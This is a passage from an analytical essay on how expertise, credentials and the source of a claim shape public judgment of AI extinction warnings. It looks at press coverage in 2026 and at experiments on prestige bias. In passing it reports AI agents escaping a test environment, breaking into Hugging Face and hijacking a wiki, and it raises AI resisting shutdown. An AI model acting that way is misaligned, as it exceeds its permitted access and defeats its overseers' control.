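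AI specialists also trespass when they dismiss the danger. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk interviewed Kaplan, an AI expert and entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford. Kaplan wouldn't rule out extinction but compared it to the chance that aliens might land tomorrow, and said people believe in the risk mainly because of films and science fiction. He is well qualified to explain what happened when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, which Mounk asked him about. But his explanation of why people are afraid is a claim about culture, and a fear that comes from films can still be justified. Field's survey suggested that many machine-learning researchers also haven't studied the argument they are judging.

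Philosophers have also criticized Yudkowsky. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares ask whether Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win, and say this is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay from November 2026, argues that they can't set the question aside so quickly, because whether a machine really wants anything affects what it will do. It also argues that much of the book makes sense only if the machine becomes conscious.

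The essay seems wrong about the need for consciousness, because Stockfish beats grandmasters whether or not it has any inner life. But the essay is right that the dictionary remark obscures a real question. Stockfish acts as if it wants to win the game, yet it doesn't try to stop anyone from unplugging the computer. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an AI whose goals extend to the world outside its task, and choosing a definition can't settle whether training produces such goals. Experiments could help answer that, and so could a philosopher who is careful about what "goal" means.

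People outside philosophy can also accuse others of bad philosophy. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the rationalist picture of AI "philosophically confused" because it never defines what a person is. David Deutsch, a physicist, had persuaded the post's writer.

Yudkowsky crossed into another field more carefully when he took his criticism of the Bank of Japan from a recognised authority. He still had to choose between experts, because the Bank employs many economists. Judging which specialists are right requires some of the knowledge that an outsider lacks.

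### Trespassers and novices

Ballantyne uses "trespassing" for experts who stray outside their field. The term clearly covers Pinker and Hinton, and it also covers Alexander, whose expertise is in psychiatry. It is less clear whether it applies to Yudkowsky, because he has no credential in any field.

Ballantyne measures expertise by evidence and skills, so Yudkowsky may have become an expert on some arguments about AI by working on them for two decades. If so, he trespasses when he writes about monetary policy or the philosophy of mind. If he isn't an expert on anything, critics should say that he doesn't know enough, because saying that he has strayed outside his field grants, perhaps without meaning to, that he has one.

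A listener should treat the charge of trespassing differently from the charge of being a novice. A trespasser has a deserved reputation in one field, and the listener has to find out where it stops applying, while a novice has no such reputation and can be judged only by the work. A missing degree isn't enough to show that someone is a novice. The critic has to identify something that a competent person would know and the speaker doesn't, as the commenters did with Pinker and instrumental convergence.

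Fame blurs this distinction, because a self-taught writer's reputation from a bestseller can impress people in the same way as a Nobel laureate's. That reputation may rest on good prose or a frightening title, so it is a worse guide than a Nobel Prize, even in the writer's best subject.

### When everyone is outside their field

If the question of whether AI could cause human extinction draws on machine learning, philosophy, security, economics and politics, everyone who answers it is trespassing in some field. It would be odd to conclude that nobody should answer, since governments and companies have to act on some view of the danger, and they will get it from less scrupulous people if scrupulous ones say nothing.

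Suppose the argument has four steps in four different fields, and an expert judges a step correctly 90% of the time in their own field and 60% of the time elsewhere. One expert working alone has a 0.9 × 0.6³, or about 19%, chance of getting all four right. Four experts who each judge the step in their own field have a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance. The numbers are invented, and real steps are rarely so separate, but the example shows why a lone expert should be tentative about an overall verdict even when each part of it seems clear, and how much experts can gain by working together.

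Ballantyne likewise recommends modesty and collaboration. Some work on AI risk is already collaborative. Alexander wrote *AI 2027* with a former OpenAI researcher and an experienced forecaster, so calling it "a psychiatrist's prediction" would be unfair. Hinton and Bengio's co-authors on their September 2026 paper about automated AI research included an economist and a philosopher.

People who can't collaborate can still consult others, but whom they consult matters a great deal. The political commentator Hanania investigated AI risk partly by talking to Pinker and Robin Hanson. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, he writes that he already happened to know these two "anti-doomers" and that the conversations shifted his views quite a bit. He is admirably open about this, but if he had known Bostrom and Russell instead, his views might well have shifted the other way.

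In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cited famous scientists and AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers. This is a sensible way for a psychiatrist to answer the claim that only companies with something to sell are worried. But the survey can't support his own estimate of one in five or higher, because the researchers are also outside their field when they estimate the probability of extinction.

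Pinker's suggestion about bets might achieve more than either man's letters, and the bets could be settled without judging either man's expertise. He and Alexander could write down what each expects by 2030 on narrower questions, such as whether a chip factory will run for a month without human workers, or whether AI systems will resist shutdown in tests that weren't designed to provoke resistance. The first question would test Pinker's belief that AI will go on needing people, and the second would test Alexander's fears about AI's goals.

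## How journalists chose experts in autumn 2026

Journalists have to choose which experts to quote long before anyone can know whether predictions about AI are correct. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 100 million views.

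### Whom the early reports quoted

Several early reports relied on Coxon and on current staff at Anthropic, the company he had left, apparently treating work at an AI company as sufficient expertise on extinction. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) called him a "big tech researcher" and supported his warning with posts by Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* called him a "Cambridge-trained mathematician" and quoted Hubinger. EURweb named Hubinger and Marks, but not the experts who it said "continue to disagree sharply" about superintelligence. The summary of Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) said that "some experts" inside the companies feared a double-digit risk of extinction.

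These are only a few reports, so they can't show what share of all the coverage went to company staff. Finding out whether reporters were responding to job titles or to what people said takes an experiment.

Coxon was a much better witness to his colleagues' fears than to whether AI will kill anyone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* pointed out that he claimed first-hand knowledge of senior researchers' private fears. He was well placed to have it, and Hubinger and Marks then confirmed that such fears exist at Anthropic. But someone who works on pretraining sees how quickly models improve, not what a superintelligence would do or how governments would respond. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, so he was making a forecast. His colleagues' agreement is much weaker evidence for that forecast than for his account of what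 they believe.

EURweb made a similar distinction when it warned readers that the 10% was Hubinger's personal estimate and not a prediction by Anthropic.

### Why a familiar warning became news

In October the British magazine Prospect asked why a junior researcher's posts had made such an impression when Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares had been saying similar things for years. It blamed an assumption that the people making a technology must know best, and found "remarkably" little scrutiny of where the claims came from. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked how anyone makes such an estimate, since Hinton himself admits that nobody knows how.

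Three years earlier, people in the White House briefing room had laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die. Coxon's job probably helps explain why he was received differently, but he had also said only that AI "could" kill everyone, whereas Yudkowsky thought it almost certainly would.

Events had changed too. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and LBC noted that, just before Coxon resigned, Reuters had revealed that another swarm of them had hijacked a German wiki. Fortune (2026) added that the public had already turned against data centres in February and March. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. People who worry about their electricity bills don't necessarily fear extinction, but they may be readier to believe that AI companies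 are reckless. Prospect allowed that Coxon's posts might have been a "final straw", so the deference to insiders it complained about is only part of the explanation.

Prospect then chose experts of a different kind, quoting a linguist, a scholar of science policy, a cognitive scientist and an AI ethicist. Jack Stilgoe, the policy scholar, warned that regulating for "a future fantasy" would distract governments from the technology they already have. Anil Seth, the cognitive scientist, said that people see consciousness where there is none because chatbots use language.

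Both men were speaking about subjects they study, but Seth was answering a different question from the one Coxon had raised, because the argument about extinction doesn't depend on consciousness. An editor who replaces company engineers with scholars of the mind may also change the article's subject.

### Emily Bender and the "sceptics box"

Prospect took part of its complaint from the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Prospect, she thinks reporters too readily believe people in the industry, whether those people promise utopia or predict doom, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". She called for "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of technology companies.

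In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), a November interview, Bender said the media ask only whether all-powerful machines will be good or bad, when the machines themselves are fiction. If she is right, a debate between an optimist from OpenAI and a pessimist from Anthropic isn't balanced, because both speakers accept the claim she disputes. This is a good criticism of how some programmes choose their guests. But it doesn't show that the claim is false, and Bender's expertise covers only part of it. TIME reported that she doesn't consider herself an AI researcher. Her knowledge of language is much more useful for judging whether a chatbot understands its words than for judging whether a swarm of agents can break into a computer network.

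Reporters did sometimes quote Emily M. Bender. In May 2026 the BBC quoted her in an article on why AI companies want people to be afraid of them, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 built its report around her warning that hype hides present harms (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). Policymakers also consult her frequently, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emily M. Bender*.

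The BBC article came out before Coxon's resignation and the Seattle report two months after it, so neither is good evidence of how journalists chose experts in September. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), a reading list published on 17 September, is more useful. It includes a recent Wired interview with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Wired had also interviewed Coxon, so at least one magazine heard both sides. But the headline on Gebru's interview called her "one of AI's fiercest critics", while a Wired headline listed in Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) called Coxon an "AI researcher". Gebru has also done AI research. Calling her a "critic" lets readers guess her position in advance, while calling Coxon a "researcher" makes him sound neutral. Two headlines can't establish a pattern, but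 they fit Bender's complaint about the sceptics box better than her complaint about being ignored.

Press attention can become a credential. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed how *AI 2027* describes its writers. Bender noted that Daniel Kokotajlo seemed to offer a place on a TIME list and a New York Times article as his qualifications. She had a point, since a newsroom may choose an expert because another newsroom already did. However, the American Academy's short profile of Bender also mentions her place on TIME's 2023 list of influential people in AI.

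### Arguments from origin

Several critics responded to Coxon's warning by asking what sort of community it came from. People argue from origin when they accept or dismiss a claim because of the place or group it came from.

Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* describes a New York Times column published that autumn by Cal Newport, a computer scientist and podcaster. Newport argued that apocalyptic talk by leading AI figures doesn't mean they have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. He thought it only reflected how rationalists "always think about A.I.", since they take rapid and total change for granted. He contrasted them with the Chinese government, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and American AI leaders with few ties to rationalism.

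The journalist Jesse Singal calls this "the Weirdo Argument". He agrees that many people in AI safety are odd, and mentions polyamory and sex parties in Berkeley, but says this is no reason to discount their claims. He is baffled by the suggestion of deferring to the Chinese Communist Party on human extinction. He also thinks it silly to treat Huang as unbiased, because hardly anyone has more to lose from a panic about AI. Singal discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved, so that readers can allow for his bias.

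Singal is right that a group's habits can't refute its arguments, but the part of Newport's column he quotes is mostly about testimony, and a group's prior beliefs do affect how strong its testimony is as evidence. Suppose an employee who was already convinced of the danger would warn the public with probability 0.9 if the company had alarming private evidence and 0.8 if it had none. The warning then multiplies the odds that such evidence exists by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If an employee with no earlier views would warn the public with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the same warning multiplies the odds by six.

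Newport has good reason to infer less from a rationalist's alarm than from another engineer's. But a warning that would have come anyway leaves the odds of catastrophe about the same, so it doesn't suggest that AI is safe. His reason also doesn't apply to evidence that outsiders can examine without trusting a rationalist's instincts, such as METR's report on what the agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

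Newport also has arguments that don't depend on where the fear came from. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program running in a loop. The program sends a language model a description of a goal and the current situation, carries out the actions in the model's response, then updates the description and repeats. Newport thinks the alarming cases involve a narrow class of agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools, few checks on their actions and a model without its usual safeguards. He wants companies to stop building those agents and doubts that they would lose much revenue.

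In an earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport objected that rationalists never explain how an AI would build a smarter one. He wrote that nobody knew how to make current systems powerful enough to do it. This is a claim about engineering, which new results could overturn, and its merit doesn't depend on how conventional rationalists are.

In the same 9 September post, Newport suspects that the companies are motivated by a "technological salvation ideology", a phrase he takes from the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker. He says that Altman, Amodei and many of their employees see themselves as prophets. This might help to explain why they build such agents, but we can't use it to predict what the agents will do.

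### Fan fiction, conduct and labels

The harshest version of the argument that warnings about AI should be judged by their source had appeared in the spring. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quoted the writer Casey Mock, who said that the doomers' way of thinking was "closer to erotic Harry Potter fan fiction" than to research and policy. Yudkowsky has written fan fiction, but Mock's more serious complaint was that doomers treat politicians as game pieces who respond sensibly to good arguments, and so failed to foresee what the Trump administration would do with a technology they had called decisive for history. Marcus gives the example of Pete Hegseth, who turned to OpenAI after Amodei refused to let the government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human control.

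That is a fair criticism of a group that wants to influence governments, though Mock didn't need to mention Harry Potter to make it. He also went too far in claiming that the doomers' predictions had been wrong "nearly without exception". *AI 2027* forecast somewhat faster progress for 2025 than occurred, but it got a good deal right about that year.

A community's conduct matters more when its members ask for trust or power. In the essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, software engineer Duncan (2026) accuses the rationalist community of incubating abusive experiments and race science, and argues that this matters now that its alumni are "asking for public trust on AI". If governments appointed some of these alumni to inspect AI companies, their past behaviour would be relevant, as it is for anyone applying for a position of trust. But that behaviour would not help anyone judge whether most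 goals give an AI a reason to resist shutdown.

Josh Marshall, founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, wrote in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* that he lacked the qualifications to judge the danger, so he tried instead to point readers to knowledgeable people arguing in good faith. He considered many ideas popular among rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists absurd, and their prominence among doomers gave him pause. But he added that this didn't justify concluding that "AI is fine". It seems right to treat the origin of the warnings as he did, as a reason to look for other sources.

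People who feared AI also labelled their opponents. Futrelle's (2026) headline in the Nation, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, made doubt sound like a refusal to face facts. In October the blogger Zvi, who wants stricter regulation of AI, complained in *AI #189* that opponents were now relying mainly on ad hominem attacks against anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists. He may be right about some of them, but the complaint doesn't fit Newport's technical objections. Sceptics also had space to make their objections, since Quillette published a long answer by Pinker that November.

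### Counting independent witnesses

Origin can also show how many separate opinions a list of names contains. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and one informed endorsement doubles the odds. Five independent endorsements multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, while five copies of one opinion only double them. Real endorsements usually fall between these extremes. If the correlation between the five opinions is 0.5, then by a standard formula they are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones, and they multiply the odds by 2^1.7, or about 3.2.

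| Five endorsements | Odds multiply by | A 10% estimate rises to |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 32 | 78% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | About 3.2 | 26% |
| Copies of one opinion | 2 | 18% |

The September warnings were far from independent of one another. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at Anthropic. Marshall, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Coxon had spent his formative years in London's rationalist circles, so his alarm may have begun before he trained a model. When Hinton called Hubinger's figure reasonable on Newsnight, viewers heard a single estimate backed by two respected people. Hinton had given estimates of his own before, so he wasn't merely repeating a colleague's, but he was responding to a figure that someone else had chosen.

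In a post that Newport quotes, Marks also wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. This could be because of who joined the company early, rather than because people worry more as they learn more. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and people who joined them early probably shared their concerns and have had the most time to be promoted.

People who learned an idea from the same source can still judge it independently. If two mathematicians learned a theorem from the same textbook and each checked the proof, each gives us a separate reason to trust it. Similarly, someone who first read about AI risk on LessWrong, then spent years training models and remained worried, adds something to the arguments published there. Reporters could ask such a person what they have seen at work that might have changed their mind.

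Sceptics share sources too. Newport borrowed his account of Silicon Valley's ideology from Becker, and Bender and her colleagues recommend Becker's book, *More Everything Forever*, for background on the same ideology. Newport was also a guest on Becker's podcast, Dreaming Against The Machine, on 22 September (*The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport*, 2026). A reporter who asked all three where fears of doom come from might hear nearly the same opinion from each. They seem more independent on technical matters. Bender denies there is a mind behind a chatbot's words, while Newport thinks that certain agents are dangerous and that language models on their own won't become superintelligent.

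Financial interests can also make separate voices less independent. Bender told El Español that apocalyptic warnings are an economic strategy, because they make the product sound powerful. That explanation could apply to a company head, but it fits Coxon poorly, since he resigned and floated a temporary ban on improving AI models. Singal pointed out that Huang has an interest in reassuring people. If five executives who profit from AI sales all say there is nothing to fear, their agreement should be given as little weight as agreement among five rationalists.

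Some people may also be paid to warn about AI. Garbage Day's *AI is still boring and also bad and also expensive* repeated a claim by the physicist and YouTube creator Sabine Hossenfelder that she had been offered money to make content about the existential threat of AI. The newsletter alleged that there were several coordinated, paid campaigns against AI. If so, one funder might be behind a dozen alarming videos. Journalists can check for this more easily than for intellectual influence, by asking each speaker who pays them.

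### Five experts, three of whom said no

Choosing experts from one field can determine the result in advance. In October 2025 the Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). A reader could easily conclude that most experts reject the risk.

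If 70% of people in one field would say no and 30% in another, five people picked at random will have a majority saying no about 84% of the time in the first field and 16% in the second. A three-to-two vote for no is about 31% likely in the first field and 13% in the second, so it should only slightly more than double the odds that the panel came from the more sceptical field. Real differences between groups can also be large, as Field's survey found between safety researchers and academics.

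The Conversation's question also reduced different views to yes or no. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could say yes because 2% is alarming, or no because it is small. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, quoted in the article's introduction, would count as a single yes.

The site published its contributors' interests. Aaron Snoswell disclosed that he had belonged to a team with an OpenAI research grant that had since ended, and the other four reported no relevant ties beyond their academic posts. A panel like this is more independent of the AI companies than Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were, but its members are less likely to know about what the companies have not yet released. An editor could invite people from both groups and ask each about the part of the argument they know best.

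## Experiments on credentials and university names

Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's chapter differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of Oxford's name, but an experimenter can keep a text the same and change only the description of its source. Researchers have run such experiments on journalists, academics and members of the public, though apparently never with a warning about AI extinction. The effects were largest when academics judged famous colleagues.

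### Science journalists

In *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?* (2023), Bottesini, Aschwanden and colleagues had 181 journalists, mostly American, each read eight one-paragraph descriptions of invented psychology findings. They randomly varied the number of participants (50–89 or 500–1,000), how representative those participants were, and the finding's p-value, a measure of how easily chance could have produced it. They also varied whether the university was more prestigious, such as Yale, or less prestigious, such as East Carolina.

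The journalists rated each finding's trustworthiness and newsworthiness from −3 to +3. In the version of the paper in Bottesini's dissertation, a large sample raised trustworthiness by 0.73 points and newsworthiness by 0.59. Affiliation with a prestigious university changed trustworthiness by −0.01 and newsworthiness by 0.03.

The study was large enough for its finding of no effect to be informative. Its 95% confidence interval for the effect of prestige on newsworthiness goes no higher than 0.16 points. If ratings follow a bell curve with roughly the spread the researchers report, an effect of that size would cause a finding from Yale to be rated higher than an otherwise similar one only about 52% of the time.

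The journalists may have been trying not to let prestige influence their answers, though. About two thirds thought they knew what the researchers were varying, and 30% of those, or about one in five overall, mentioned university prestige. On average, the journalists also disagreed that prestige makes a study more valid. Someone with that opinion might deliberately ignore the university's name in a survey but still open an email from Yale before others at work.

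A university's prestige could also influence journalists indirectly. Many said they look at which journal published a study, and a researcher at a famous university may find it easier to publish in a famous journal. Many also said they rely on outside experts. The experiment didn't test how they choose those experts, the decision that mattered most in the coverage of Coxon's resignation.

Data on real coverage suggest that prestige may matter more than the ratings imply. *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* examines 47 papers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that newspapers covered in the 1990s. Papers from more prestigious universities received more articles (p = 0.0017), and coverage was much more strongly related to university prestige than to the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite it. But the papers weren't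 randomly assigned to universities, and prestigious universities may have had better press offices or produced more striking results.

If the journalists did ignore prestige, they may have been right to. Times Higher Education's *Papers that get more media coverage ‘less likely to replicate’* (2023) reports a study of psychology papers in which a university's prestige was not associated with whether other researchers could reproduce a finding, but the authors' experience was. Experience is closer to a track record than to a credential, so this is some support for judging researchers by what they have done.

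Bottesini's result may not apply to every journalist who covers AI. The Journalist's Resource cautions against generalising from it even to all science journalists. The researchers recruited participants through a co-author's professional contacts, and 35% of them had studied natural science at graduate level. Political reporters like those at the White House briefing in 2023 may depend more on titles.

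### Academics who review papers

Academics reacted much more strongly to a famous name. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper that two of its authors, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was early in his career and had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the university name didn't vary.

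A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. In the cleanest comparison, the invitation named no author, and reviewers saw Inoua's name, Smith's name or no name only when they opened the manuscript. The name therefore couldn't affect who agreed to review. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
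|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

The odds that a reviewer recommended rejection were about 6.5 times higher under Inoua's name than under Smith's. Smith's fame helped the paper somewhat more than Inoua's obscurity hurt it. Compared with the version without a name, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by about 17.

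These reviewers were more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions when they saw Smith's name, even though they could read the whole argument. Yudkowsky thought authority should matter least in that situation. Huber and colleagues think reviewers assumed, consciously or not, that a prominent researcher's paper would be good.

Some of this could be reasonable, since a reviewer can't check everything and a laureate may be less likely to have made a hidden mistake. But reviewers can see whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data, so letting the name influence that judgment is harder to defend.

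Prominence also affected whether people agreed to review the paper. Of those who replied to an invitation that named an author, 38.5% agreed when it named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. But the people who agreed to review for Inoua were also more lenient. When the researchers included the effect of this self-selection, Inoua's disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant.

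The experiment used only one paper and one pair of names. The names may also have suggested different nationalities to some reviewers, which could account for part of the gap. Smith was writing in the broad field in which he won his prize, so the result doesn't show that reviewers would defer to him on, say, computer security. It is therefore weak evidence about how people treat Hinton's views on politics.

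A computer science conference provides evidence from many more papers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, assigned most of 500 submissions to four reviewers each. Two could see the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review), and two couldn't (double-blind review). The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to allow for each paper's quality, then estimated how much an author's standing changed the odds of a favourable score:

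- A famous author multiplied the odds by 1.63. "Famous" meant at least 100 publications, including three or more at earlier meetings of the conference.
- An author from one of the top 50 computer science universities multiplied them by 1.58.
- An author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied them by 2.10.

For a paper with a 25% chance of a favourable score, affiliation with a top university would raise the chance to about 35%, and affiliation with a top company to about 41%. These estimates are too uncertain to show that companies really had the bigger advantage, so they don't support a link between the higher company figure and reporters' trust in Anthropic's staff.

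Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this method can find bias where none exists. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. If papers from top universities really are better, these noisy scores will capture only part of the difference, and the rest will look like favouritism. Under some plausible conditions, the chance of a false alarm was 50% or more, instead of the intended 5%. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh didn't claim that reviewers at the conference were unbiased.

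By a rough calculation, adjusting for the average of two blind scores that correlate at 0.38 removes only about 55% of a real difference in quality (2 × 0.38/1.38). The remaining 45% could explain the entire university effect only if papers from top universities scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher in blind review, and the entire company effect only if papers from top companies scored more than one standard deviation higher. These gaps are large, so some of the favouritism is probably real, but the published figures may well exaggerate it.

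Earlier studies, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had accepted them, with invented authors at invented institutions. Three people noticed, and reviewers rejected eight of the remaining nine papers. Without resubmissions under the original names, we can't tell how many the journals would have rejected anyway. Blank's study of 1,498 economics papers found that hiding names made no significant difference to authors from the top or bottom institutions, while those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports only weak evidence of such a bias in reviews of abstracts.

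Peer reviewers differ from the public in that they know the famous names in their field, have professional reasons to care about status, and decide whether other people's work gets published. A finance professor will probably recognise Vernon Smith's name, but most newspaper readers won't.

### Members of the public

People outside a field may not use prestige to judge research even when they recognise it. In *Plausibility of scientific findings*, Sheremet and Deviatko asked Russian university students to rate the plausibility of short research summaries from outside their own specialisms on a scale from 0 to 10. The first experiment had 429 participants and compared a highly ranked university with no named university. The second had 344 participants and added a lower-ranked university.

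Prestige had no significant effect in either experiment. Students in a separate test had rated the highly ranked universities as more prestigious, so participants probably noticed the difference. The differences between subjects were much larger. Neuroscience findings scored about 0.6 points higher than sociology findings in the first experiment and 1.5 points higher in the second. But each subject had only one text, so these differences may be due to the particular findings. The researchers also suggest that prestige might matter when readers have to choose between conflicting claims, as readers of warnings about AI usually do.

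*Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes an experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues, who attributed statements that sounded profound but made little sense to either a scientist or a guru. People around the world rated the scientist's statement as more profound. This "Einstein effect" was strongest among atheists, while religious participants tended to find meaning in both. These ratings suggest that the "impressive noises" Yudkowsky described can impress people when a scientist makes them. However, the difference between a scientist and a guru is much larger than the difference between Yale and East Carolina.

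The closest experiment on AI is about its environmental effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could reduce energy use in buildings, others read that its electricity use could rival a country's, and a control group read nothing. Each text cited either scientific research or a news article. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100.

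| Message | Change when it cited a scientist | Change when it cited the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The message moved opinion by about 50 points from one extreme to the other, while the source moved it by two points at most. The source made a significant difference on only one question, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many questions, chance alone could easily produce one such result.

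This seems to be good evidence that content matters more than a brief mention of a source, but it is weaker evidence about credentials. The news articles reported research, so readers of either version could reasonably think the claim came from scientists. The texts also didn't describe anyone's degree, field or university.

In June 2025, researchers associated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported on surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* attributes this mainly to concern that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. The phrase "AI scientist" covers both a Berkeley professor and an engineer at OpenAI, so these results don't show which of them people would believe about extinction.

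Older studies that Sheremet and Deviatko cite, including some on stem cells, found that people trust publicly funded university scientists more than scientists with private funding. This finding might apply to AI when a company says its product is safe. It less clearly applies to an employee who warns against the product, because people may find a speaker more credible when the message goes against the speaker's interests.

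### Applying the results to AI extinction

No published experiment seems to have varied the credentials of someone giving a warning about AI extinction. The two closest studies couldn't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the argument. Field chose Russell's passage partly because Russell is a "highly esteemed expert", but each passage had a different author. Everyone surveyed for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* heard the same speaker.

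The experiments on other subjects disagree partly because they tested different things. Bottesini and colleagues compared one university with another, and Huber and colleagues compared a laureate with a beginner, Inoua. The gap between Hinton and Yudkowsky is more like the one between the laureate and Inoua, but it is larger in one respect, since Inoua had an academic post and Yudkowsky has no degree. None of these experiments compared a speaker with a degree to one without.

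Political cues could also be much stronger than academic ones. In the surveys that ScienceBlog describes, Americans' views of AI scientists hadn't become partisan, "at least not yet", according to the lead author, Dror Walter. If the subject does become partisan, some readers may care more about whether a speaker seems to be on their side than where the speaker works. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, who both signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, would probably persuade different people, though neither has expertise in AI.

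The finance reviewers read a whole paper and still responded strongly to the author's name, so the length of a text may matter less than one might expect. A title should still make less difference to readers of a whole book than to readers of a paragraph, because they have more chance to judge the argument. A prominent author may also attract more readers to a long argument, as Smith's name attracted reviewers.

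People's answers to researchers can also differ from what they do at work. A journalist with an hour before a deadline may phone whichever professor answers quickly, without considering whether professors are more trustworthy than other sources. An editor might commission an interview with a Nobel laureate because readers will click on it. Asking them to rate an invented finding would not reveal these motives.

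### The missing experiment

A better test would give every reader the same warning, perhaps a 400-word version of the four-step argument, and credit it to a professor of computer science, a philosopher at the same university, a self-taught writer with no degree, or nobody. The three speakers should have the same number of years working on AI risk, so that readers don't confuse a missing degree with a lack of experience.

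| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Professor and philosopher | Whether the speaker's field matters |
| Philosopher and self-taught writer | Whether a degree and a university post matter when neither person trained in AI |
| Professor and unnamed speaker | Whether a professorship helps |
| Self-taught writer and unnamed speaker | Whether having no degree hurts |

Researchers could run such an experiment without inventing an author. Tomkins and colleagues refused to lie to their participants, and Huber and colleagues used a paper that both named authors had written. A professor, a philosopher and a self-taught writer could likewise write a warning about AI catastrophe together, and each reader would see a description of only one of them. Leaving out their names would keep their fame from influencing readers.

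Half the readers in each group should receive a version with an important step missing. If the professor's faulty version persuades readers as well as the complete one, they are probably relying on the professor's title instead of the argument. If the speaker's identity matters less to readers who can spot the missing step, Yudkowsky's rule describes those readers fairly well.

The public and journalists need separate samples. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that 394 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Comparing each of the four speakers with the others requires a stricter threshold for statistical significance, which raises the number to about 600 per group, or 2,400 people for the complete warning alone. Participants could estimate the risk and also choose whether to read a longer version, since a credential may matter most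 before people read the argument.

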